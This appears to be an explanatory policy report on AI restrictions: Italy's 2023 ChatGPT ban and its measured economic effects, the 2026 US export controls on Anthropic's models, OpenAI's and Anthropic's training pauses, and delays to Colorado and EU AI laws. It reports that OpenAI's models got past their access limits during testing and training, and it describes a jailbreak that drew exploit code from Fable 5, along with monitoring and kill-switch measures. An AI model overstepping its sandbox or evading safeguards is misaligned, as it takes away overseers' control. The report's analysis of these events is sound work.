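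The papers also measure activity differently. *Beyond Code* counts every change, while the 2024 paper mainly records whether a user did anything of a given kind that day, so a programmer who makes four code changes instead of eight still counts as active. This difference probably explains part of the gap, but Kreitmeir and Raschky report a broadly similar pattern when they use counts.

The definition of a beginner also differs between the studies. In the 2024 paper, the less experienced group is about half of the users and includes people with six years on GitHub, whereas *Beyond Code* looks separately at the newest quarter. People who had just started to program may have depended on ChatGPT more than people with a few years' practice, or in different ways. No study has tested this by applying both definitions to the same data, so it remains uncertain whether the ban helped or hurt beginners.

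The weekly figures in *Beyond Code* also vary more than its average suggests. Compared with the last week before the ban, output was down 7.9% in the first week, 2.9% in the second, 0.7% in the third and 7.4% in the fourth. The drops in the second and third weeks could easily be due to chance. The fourth week included a public holiday on a Tuesday, and many Italians may have taken the Monday off as well. The study adjusts for the number of working days but can't adjust for extra days off that people chose to take.

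All of these figures are averages over everyone on GitHub in Italy, whether or not they used ChatGPT. If a third of them used it and the ban affected only those users, an average fall of 6.4% would mean a fall of about 19% among them. The studies don't show what the true share was. They also leave out companies' private code, where much paid programming happens.

### Financial analysts, share prices and hotel reviews

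There is less research on other groups, but it suggests that the ban affected more than programming. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) studied 177 financial analysts who forecast the earnings of 112 Italian companies. About a third of the analysts worked in Italy. The rest covered the same companies from abroad and kept their access to ChatGPT, so any news about a company should have affected both groups. During the ban, the analysts in Italy became 10.9% less likely to issue a forecast for a given company in a given month, relative to those abroad.

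In the published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025) add that forecasts became less accurate. They also ran AI-text detectors on the analysts' reports and found that analysts in Italy used AI less during the ban. Universities distrust such detectors because they make mistakes, but the mistakes matter less in a comparison of averages, provided the error rate was the same before and during the ban.

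The 2023 version of the paper also has the most dramatic estimate of the ban's cost. Shares in Italian companies in the industries most exposed to generative AI, such as information and professional services, fell by about 9% relative to similar companies elsewhere in Europe. Smaller and younger companies did worse. The Italian stock market as a whole showed no significant reaction.

The 9% is too large to be the value of the work lost in those four weeks. A company that shut down completely for four weeks would lose about 8% of one year's output, and its share price depends on profits over many years. Investors may have feared that Italy would restrict AI for much longer, and Bertomeu and colleagues suggest a similar reason why the shares did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Other news about these companies may also have affected their share prices.

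*The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews* (Gu and Spann, 2025) compared TripAdvisor reviews of hotels in Italy with those in Germany and France. It concluded that access to ChatGPT increases the number of reviews people write on desktop computers. It is debatable whether travellers lose anything when there are fewer such reviews, so this is better evidence that people used ChatGPT than that the ban did harm.

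### How many Italians evaded the ban

There is good evidence that many Italians looked for a way round the block. Using synthetic control, Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated that Google searches about VPNs rose by 52.2 percentage points on 3 April, the first working day of the ban, and by an average of 20.6 points over that week. These are points on an index of the topic's popularity relative to other searches in Italy, so they don't show what share of Italians looked for a VPN or installed one.

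The same paper looked at Tor, a free network that hides where a user is connecting from. Ordinary use of Tor barely changed, but the number of Italians connecting through "bridges" was about 9.4% higher over the week. Bridges are entry points that Tor doesn't list publicly, which makes them harder to block. These connections measure behaviour more directly than searches do, although nobody knows how many of those people were trying to reach ChatGPT.

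Searches for VPNs faded within days. Kreitmeir and Raschky, who could not get daily figures on VPN use, take this as a sign that people had found a way around the ban, but the searches would also have faded if people had given up.

For *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans*, Bolici, Varone and Diana (2024) collected 15,005 Italian posts about ChatGPT from X. In 14 of them the writers said they were using a VPN, 17 explained how to use one, and 11 advertised other chatbots. Searches for PizzaGPT, one of those chatbots, also rose. So some people evaded the ban, but 14 posts can't show how common this was.

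*Beyond Code* tries to keep VPN use from distorting its estimates by looking only at the first week of the ban, assuming that few people had started using a VPN by then. Search data cast doubt on that assumption, because searches for VPNs peaked on the first working day. But VPN use would make the measured effects smaller than the true ones, so it can't explain the fall in output.

Italians had few lawful substitutes. The 2024 paper states that two rival chatbots, Claude and Google's Bard, remained accessible, but Bonabi and colleagues give later European launch dates for both. Programmers could still pay for GitHub Copilot. Output fell by 5.2% in projects written in languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% in projects in other languages. *Beyond Code* treats these results as similar and concludes that few people switched to Copilot. The gap could be chance, but a smaller fall in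 the fully supported languages is what one would expect if some people did switch.

AI use among analysts fell, which shows that the ban kept some people from using ChatGPT. If almost everyone had evaded it, it would have had almost no effect after the first few days. Bertomeu and colleagues point out that many employers restrict what staff can install on the company network, while programmers who work for themselves can use what they like. The ban was therefore probably fairly effective in large companies but often evaded by people on their own computers. This evidence isn't enough to support the claim that Italy had to lift the ban because it could not enforce it.

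### Whether the cost was too high

The evidence that the ban did too much economic harm is also mixed. A 6.4% loss of output would be serious for a software company if it lasted, but the 2024 paper found no overall loss. The losses were also uneven, and a regulator may hear a great deal from the people who lose most, even when the average loss is small.

The ban was unpopular on X. Bolici and colleagues used a language model to classify the tone of the posts, and found that the share of negative posts rose from 34% in the week before the ban to 61% during it, then fell back to 36%. They also read a random sample of 750 posts, of which 152 gave a reason for or against the ban. About a third of those 152 supported it, mostly for privacy reasons.

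Of the 100 critical posts, only 12 were mainly about harm to businesses. Another 22 complained that Italy was falling behind other countries, 25 called the ban authoritarian, and 22 called it pointless because other companies already had everyone's data. People who post about ChatGPT on X are not typical Italians, but even among them the economic cost was one complaint among several.

The findings of these studies are also unlikely to have persuaded the Garante, because it set its conditions for lifting the order on 11 April and the earliest study is dated 20 April. The Garante could still have responded to complaints from businesses or from politicians such as Salvini. But none of the studies examines how it reached its decision or shows that harm from the ban led it to lift the order.

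Jeremy Bertomeu, an economist who co-wrote the study of analysts, thinks the Garante should have weighed the costs first. In *A cautionary tale* (Savat 2023), he argues that regulators should always base policy on "careful cost-benefit analyses and public input". The studies so far provide only part of such an analysis, because none of them estimates the value of the privacy notices, opt-outs and age checks that Italians got in return.

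Four weeks is also too short to measure the harm a lasting ban would do. People might adapt, as Samsung's staff did to an in-house model, or their losses might grow as they learned fewer new skills. The estimates are for the ChatGPT of early 2023, so losing today's coding agents would probably harm programmers much more.

### Blocking a website and limiting training

Even if every Italian had evaded the ban, that would be weak evidence about whether governments could limit the training of frontier AI. ChatGPT kept running for the rest of the world throughout April 2023, so an Italian who wanted to use it only needed a VPN, which takes a few minutes to set up and costs little or nothing.

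Someone who wanted to evade a limit on training frontier models would need tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, running together for weeks or months in data centres that can use as much electricity as a town. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, and few developers can afford enough of them. A VPN wouldn't help, because it only gives remote access to a finished model. Inspectors would also have a fairly small number of large sites to watch, whereas Italy would have had to watch millions of phones and laptops.

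Companies could also get around limits on training by moving the work to a country without a limit, splitting it between several sites, or finding methods that need fewer chips. The first is similar to how Italians used VPNs to connect through countries without a ban. Whether inspectors could catch any of this depends on how governments enforce the limit, and Italian programmers' use of VPNs doesn't help predict that.

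The Italian evidence is more relevant to deployment limits, especially when one country restricts a model that a company still offers everywhere else. For models that anyone can download, limits may be harder to enforce than this evidence suggests. Running such a model takes far less hardware than training it, and once people have copies, there is no company like OpenAI that a regulator can order to cut them off.

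## Pauses and release limits on frontier AI in practice

Developers and governments have also restricted frontier models, mostly in 2026. An earlier case was GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, but released progressively larger versions that year. In August, two graduate students published their own model of the same size as the full version. OpenAI released the full version in November, nearly nine months after the announcement, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

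The restrictions of 2026 went further. The US government made Anthropic withdraw two models that people were already using. Anthropic and OpenAI also held back training, so the restrictions included pauses in training as well as limits on deployment.

| Restriction | Length | Who could end it | Condition for ending it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 18 days from 12 June | Commerce Department | Better safeguards and promises to cooperate | Conditional lifting |
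| OpenAI's pause in some training | Two weeks in summer | OpenAI | Stronger security and monitoring | Ended by August |
| Hold on OpenAI's largest planned training run of this kind | Open-ended | OpenAI | More evidence that its models behave as intended | Still on hold on 18 August |
| OpenAI's wider halt | 11 days from 20 September | OpenAI | A confirmed repair and further testing | Ended on 1 October |
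| Anthropic's delay of its next model | At least six weeks, to January | Anthropic | Enough progress on security and alignment | Running in early December |
| Anthropic's hold on general release of new frontier models | Open-ended | Anthropic | Better filters against misuse | Running in early December |
| Anthropic's wait before using a new model for research | 14 days per model | Anthropic | None | Expires for each model |

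The three restrictions that clearly ended each lasted less than three weeks, even shorter than Italy's order against ChatGPT. But all three left new rules or promises behind.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to defend computer systems.

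Three days later the US Commerce Department placed both models under export controls. The order barred foreign nationals from using them inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone (Anthropic, 2026, *Redeploying Fable 5*).

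The government cited national security. *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, describes concerns that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could misuse advanced models. The immediate trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

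Anthropic thought this mattered little. It tried the same tasks on weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and many could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the exploit code. The company also said it had set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin, and that Amazon's technique had only got past the filters within this margin.

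If Anthropic is right, the order kept foreigners from getting help they could easily have got elsewhere. But the company had an interest in reaching that conclusion, and its tests covered only the technique in Amazon's report. Officials who had just learned of one flaw in the safeguards could reasonably worry about others. The order was therefore precautionary, even though it followed a specific finding.

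The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June it let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that their negotiations had yielded "significant progress", according to the timeline in *Fable's Return and Fallout*. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stopped Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding. The Commerce Department's testing centre reviewed the safeguards before the US lifted the controls, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*.

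### What Anthropic agreed to

The department dropped its licence requirement in exchange for security commitments, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Lutnick listed three in his letter: Anthropic would look for and address security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models.

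Anthropic's own announcement was more specific. The company promised to:

- give government testers early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that they can test the models and their safeguards before a broad release
- tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) and patterns of misuse
- provide staff and computing power for joint research on AI security
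- work towards a voluntary security standard for all frontier developers

Some of this cooperation began before the order, since Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years. But the promises also cover models Anthropic has not built yet, so the government's involvement will probably long outlast the 18-day restriction.

The new arrangement is formally voluntary, but Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A company that has lost its two best models overnight has a strong reason to seek approval for the next one, even if no law requires it.

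Italy's Garante published its conditions while ChatGPT was still unavailable. The Commerce Department's terms seem to have become public only when it withdrew the controls, so it is hard for other developers to know what would lead to a similar order or end one.

Anthropic complained that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, and it is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. Their proposal scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

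Circumvention can't explain why this order ended so quickly, because Anthropic had switched its models off everywhere and a VPN couldn't restore access. Few people had probably come to depend on Fable 5 in the three days before its withdrawal, so dependence is an unlikely explanation too.

The reduced-risk explanation fits better, because Anthropic fixed the problem Amazon had found. It also mattered that the department could lift the controls without Congress and had its own reason to want the model back. Lutnick said the work on Fable 5 would strengthen American leadership in AI.

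### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and at first gave access only to a small group of vetted partners. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in late June that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

This was a request, so OpenAI could have refused. But refusing would have been risky, because the government had just forced a competitor to withdraw its models.

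Because the government had requested this limit rather than ordered it, it had no order to lift. It also published no conditions for OpenAI to meet. OpenAI could end the limit by launching the model more widely, with the government's agreement or at least without its objection. Limits like this one are easy to miss in a count of restrictions because they can look from outside like an ordinary gradual launch.

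### OpenAI's two pauses

Both of OpenAI's pauses came after its models got past limits on what they could access during testing or training. Another cause of the first pause was Astra, a model the company was still developing.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. On 1 September, it concluded that the model met the "critical" threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

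OpenAI's written policy on dangerous capabilities required it to slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards for doing them well. OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

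Much of OpenAI's other work continued, but some stayed paused for longer. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI was using smaller runs to check its safeguards and study how its models behaved. Many jobs involving Astra also had to wait until engineers could move them to more secure systems, with safety research going first.

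Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping, and that the leading companies had settled on the milder word "pacing".

The second pause was broader but shorter. On 20 September OpenAI stopped one training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), it decided to resume only after confirming that it had closed a gap in its network restrictions and doing more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

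Neither pause had a fixed end date, and OpenAI never described either as a mistake. It resumed work when it judged its systems secure enough. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that applied to Astra, sets out how the company makes such decisions about safeguards. An advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the process. All three are part of OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in resuming work.

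Outsiders also had little chance to check these pauses. OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause after it had ended. Its announcement on 23 October that it had resumed the training halted in September came three weeks after the restart. Few people outside a company can tell whether a training run has stopped, whereas pupils can see at once whether their school has blocked a website.

### The rules OpenAI kept

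The September halt led to a lasting ban on internet access for frontier models during training, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The ban may be fairly easy to keep, because a model can still practise searching on a stored copy of the web. OpenAI was already using such a copy in the run it stopped in September.

In November, OpenAI set out its safeguards for research, internal use and public release in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Training stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

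Under other rules, which date from August, OpenAI isolates jobs that run model-written code and monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. When the monitoring system finds a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Pausing has therefore become a routine response to a single suspicious job, as well as an emergency measure.

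OpenAI estimates that monitoring under these rules adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models, and says the new security work has caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company still bears some of these burdens long after its pauses ended, so the length of the pauses understates their effect.

OpenAI may go further. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which the company published during the September halt, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments that the aviation and nuclear industries use. If developers followed this rule strictly, a run would stay paused until someone had shown that it was safe to continue. But OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star"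 and admits that developers will struggle to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft.

The pauses delayed Astra's release only briefly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about three months after it first slowed work on the model.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic said in August that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. But on 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a training delay in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He had called for a slowdown in AI development in the first part, published in September, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

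Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text and other data. Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to better protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. No incident prompted the delay, according to the passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

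The training run will start in January at the earliest. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress. Anthropic alone will judge whether the progress is good enough. The delay is still in effect, so it isn't yet clear whether the company would extend it if a competitor released a much better model over the winter.

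Amodei announced two other limits. Anthropic is holding back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, with no end date set. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. Amodei described this wait as a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. The wait ends automatically, so the research can begin without anyone deciding that the model is safe.

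A commenter under StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. That could slow the company for longer than the delay, depending on how many people move and for how long.

### How much time a six-week delay gains

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, modelled the training delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, about 6% of the six weeks.

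Both could be right. Amodei was writing about Anthropic's position in the race, and the forecasters about when dangerous capabilities would arrive.

A delay at one company can have little effect on when the first model with a dangerous ability arrives if its competitors keep going. Suppose Anthropic would have built such a model on 1 June and a competitor on 4 June. If Anthropic loses six weeks, the first such model arrives on 4 June, three days later than it would have. If the competitor was already ahead, Anthropic's delay doesn't change the date at all.

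Anthropic's researchers also kept working on a smaller scale during the delay. They may find improvements that make the January run more productive, and so recover some of the lost time.

The estimate is strong evidence that a pause by one company gains the world little time. It is weaker evidence against Anthropic's decision, because the company mainly wanted its next model to be better aligned and harder to steal. Those improvements could justify the pause even if it delays dangerous capabilities by only three days. A pause that bound all the leading developers would avoid much of this problem, since no competitor could use the time to catch up.

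Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, has a more basic objection to Amodei's argument that Anthropic can induce other companies to adopt good practices by showing that they are possible. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he replies that Anthropic's own race to build superintelligence also induces others to race, and that even its best practices are "woefully inadequate". On this view, a six-week delay does little to offset the harm Anthropic does by competing at all.

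### Weaker promises to pause

Developers had promised to pause long before they did so. Ahead of an international summit on AI safety in 2023, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* suggested that developers set risk thresholds in advance and be ready to pause development or deployment if their safeguards weren't in place. Several companies made similar commitments. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared companies' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and listed conditions for halting development among their shared features.

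Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was one of the strictest such policies when it appeared in September 2023. The company promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to make them safe. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did. It now said it would delay development if it was leading the race and the company's leaders thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

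The new wording weakened the commitment. The old policy required Anthropic to stop if its safeguards were inadequate, even if that meant falling behind. The new one required a delay only if there was danger and Anthropic was also in the lead.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that the company would not help anyone by stopping training while its competitors raced ahead. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development and the world could become less safe. It also promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, which would make its decisions easier to criticise.

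Chris Painter of METR told *Time* that the change was a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with AI's capabilities. He also worried that, without firm thresholds, danger could increase gradually without setting off an alarm.

The AI Futures Project's estimate supports Kaplan's argument, since it suggests that one company pausing alone would gain the world very little time. But a promise to pause is most useful when pausing would hurt the company that made it, and Anthropic dropped its promise partly to avoid that harm. So regulators and competitors have less reason to rely on the next voluntary promise, from Anthropic or anyone else.

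In August, OpenAI's policy required the company to slow work on Astra, but OpenAI was already rewriting the policy. The company explained that its models were approaching or reaching thresholds mostly dating from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI says the new version will build on the old one and cover more of the training process, so it may be stricter. Even so, both companies changed their rules at about the time those rules began to constrain them.

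Anthropic's November delay shows that a company can still pause after weakening its promise to do so. Amodei doesn't want to rely on such decisions, and has proposed legislation that would limit the speed of AI self-improvement and help pace frontier development across the industry.

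## AI laws delayed or rewritten before they took effect

A law is harder to abandon than a company's promise to pause, but legislators can weaken it before it takes effect. In 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI law, but repealed it in 2026, seven weeks before it was due to start. The European Union postponed a large part of its AI Act six days before that part was due to apply.

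### Colorado's AI Act

The Colorado law covered "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Companies that made or used them had to guard against discrimination, assess the risks and tell people when AI played a part in a decision about them. Governor Jared Polis signed the law "with reservations" on 17 May 2024 and asked industry to help "fine tune the provisions" before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). It was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, which left more than 20 months for changes.

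Legislators failed to agree on changes to Colorado's AI Act in their regular session of 2025, and Representative Brianna Titone, one of the law's sponsors, blocked a last-minute delay with a filibuster. Governor Polis put the law on the agenda of a special session that August. He was worried about the law's cost to businesses and to state and local governments, according to Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025). The session's main purpose was to close a $750 million gap in the state budget, so the state had its own reason to care about cost.

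More than 100 companies and organisations hired about 150 lobbyists to influence the main bill, according to an Axios count quoted by Simon in *Colorado’s AI Act*. Leading Democrats thought they had a deal on Sunday night, but by Monday it had collapsed over how far developers should be liable when their systems discriminate. Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader and the law's main author, then cut his 13-page rewrite so that it only delayed the law's start to 30 June 2026. The Colorado Sun (2025) reports that the bill passed by 29–3 in the Senate and 48–14 in the House, and that nearly all the votes against came from Democrats.

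The legislature repealed the law less than nine months after Simon wrote that it "refuses to be moved". The delay had left every duty in place, but it gave opponents another legislative session and time to go to court. Simon had thought the outcome showed the law's strength, because so much lobbying had won a delay of only a few months. He had expected wholesale changes to become "practically impossible" as the new date approached.

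Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026, arguing that its AI law violated the right to free speech by making developers build the state's views into their systems (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law*). The US Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. It objected that the law compelled developers to discriminate and also allowed them to discriminate to promote diversity (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*).

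Senators introduced a replacement on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The final votes were 34–1 in the Senate and 57–6 in the House, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

Polis had wanted changes for two years, so the lawsuit probably explains the speed of the repeal better than the decision to change the law. It may also have affected the new law's content. The new law omits a diversity provision that the Justice Department had challenged, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026).

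### What survived the rewrite

The new law applies when a system "materially influences" an important decision about someone, for example by ranking job applicants. The table is based mainly on the comparison in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

| Subject | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | A specific duty of care | Dropped, though older discrimination laws still apply |
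| Risk management and impact assessments | Required | Dropped |
| Notices to the attorney general about risks | Required | Dropped, but companies must keep records for three years |
| Telling people about the system | Required | Kept |
| Explaining an unfavourable decision | Required | Kept, with a 30-day deadline |
| Challenging the decision | Right to appeal | Human review where "commercially reasonable", and correction of wrong data |
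| Developers' documentation for customers | Required | Kept in a simpler form |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, who must usually allow 60 days to fix a violation until 2030 |

The replacement removed most of the precautionary part of the 2024 law, which required a company to look for discrimination before it harmed anyone. Under the new version, a person who is turned down can ask why and request a review.

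PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) defends the change as a shift of attention from the technology to its effects on people. Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, called the first one "pretty aggressive" and said he had been "maybe a little bit ahead of my time", according to CBS News (2026). Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) also lists Titone as a sponsor, although in 2025 she had accused technology companies of refusing any liability. Her support is some evidence of a real compromise, but she and Rodriguez were also facing a federal lawsuit that might have left them with no law.

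Legislators removed the impact assessments. If the only problem had been that the old duties were unworkable, they could have simplified the assessments or limited them to large companies. "Refinement" fairly describes the changes to the notices and reviews, but not the removal of the assessments.

The replacement is due to apply from 1 January 2027, 11 months after the original start date. The attorney general's draft rules for implementing it presume that a system influenced a decision if the person making the decision saw the system's output and reached the same result. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the person may have reached that result for independent reasons.

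Crenshaw also asks for at least 12 months between the final rules and when companies must comply. So business groups wanted more time even after legislators had removed the most expensive duties. The request has some basis, because the final rules were due only shortly before companies would have to comply. The attorney general has offered to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw points out that this promise isn't binding.

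The court case may delay enforcement anyway. On 27 April, with both sides' agreement, a magistrate judge barred the attorney general from acting on any violation that occurs up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request to block the law. The *Minute Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, 2026) also covers violations of the replacement law and is not limited to xAI.

The order is unclear about when xAI must file that request. Davis Wright Tremaine took the deadline to be 28 days after the new law, or 11 June at the latest. But the order can also be read as giving xAI 28 days from the adoption of final rules. If so, Colorado's law could take effect in January with nobody able to enforce it for weeks or months.

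### The EU's high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its rules apply in stages. In July 2026 the EU amended this timetable with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
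| High-risk AI built into products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Prohibited practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, with two practices added to the list |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement powers over those developers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 and the Council, which represents the member states, did so on 29 June, according to datenrecht.ch (2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July. This benefited companies that had waited to see whether the August deadline would move, since those that had prepared on time had spent the money earlier than necessary.

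The official reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and open to human oversight, for example, but companies need standards to know which tests and procedures will satisfy a regulator. Council of the European Union (2026) cites the "delayed preparation of standards", and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says that companies should have the standards and guidelines before the rules apply.

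The EU's delay is easier to defend than Colorado's, because the EU kept most of the high-risk duties and mainly changed their dates. The Commission first proposed starting the rules once the standards were ready, with the new dates as the latest possible start, but the final law fixes the dates. If the standards are late again, companies will be able to make the same argument for another delay in 2027.

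Political pressure to reduce regulation also played a part. The amendment is part of a series of ten packages that simplify EU law on subjects from farming to defence, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). So the AI rules might have come under review even if the standards had been ready.

In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause on both the high-risk rules and the duties for general-purpose models. The EU postponed only the high-risk rules. Developers of general-purpose models already had an official guide to compliance, the code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. There are also far fewer of these developers than companies that use AI in hiring or lending.

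The rules most relevant to frontier AI therefore went ahead on time. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to test general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law firm Steptoe notes that the amendment did not suspend the developers' duties or the existing prohibitions. The amendment also gave the Commission's AI Office a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

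### Biden's order and the chip controls

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, did take effect. It used a defence production law to make developers of very large models report their safety tests to the government. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025. Trump revoked the order that day, just under 15 months after it was signed, without needing anyone else's approval.

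The Commerce Department announced the government's AI Safety Institute in the same week as Biden's order. The institute outlasted the order, but with a new name and a narrower mission.

Limits on selling advanced chips to China also depend on executive power, but they have had a less simple history:

- On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China.
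- In October 2023 it tightened the limits to cover chips that Nvidia, the leading maker, had designed to stay just below them.
- In January 2025, in Biden's last week, it issued a rule limiting chip sales to most of the world, with most duties due to start on 15 May.
- In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for China.
- On 13 May 2025 it announced that it would rescind the worldwide rule, two days before companies had to comply.
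- In July 2025 it told Nvidia that it would license H20 sales after all.
- In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200, with the government taking 25% of the revenue. The Commerce Department changed its licensing rules to permit this in January 2026, but kept stricter treatment for Nvidia's best chips.

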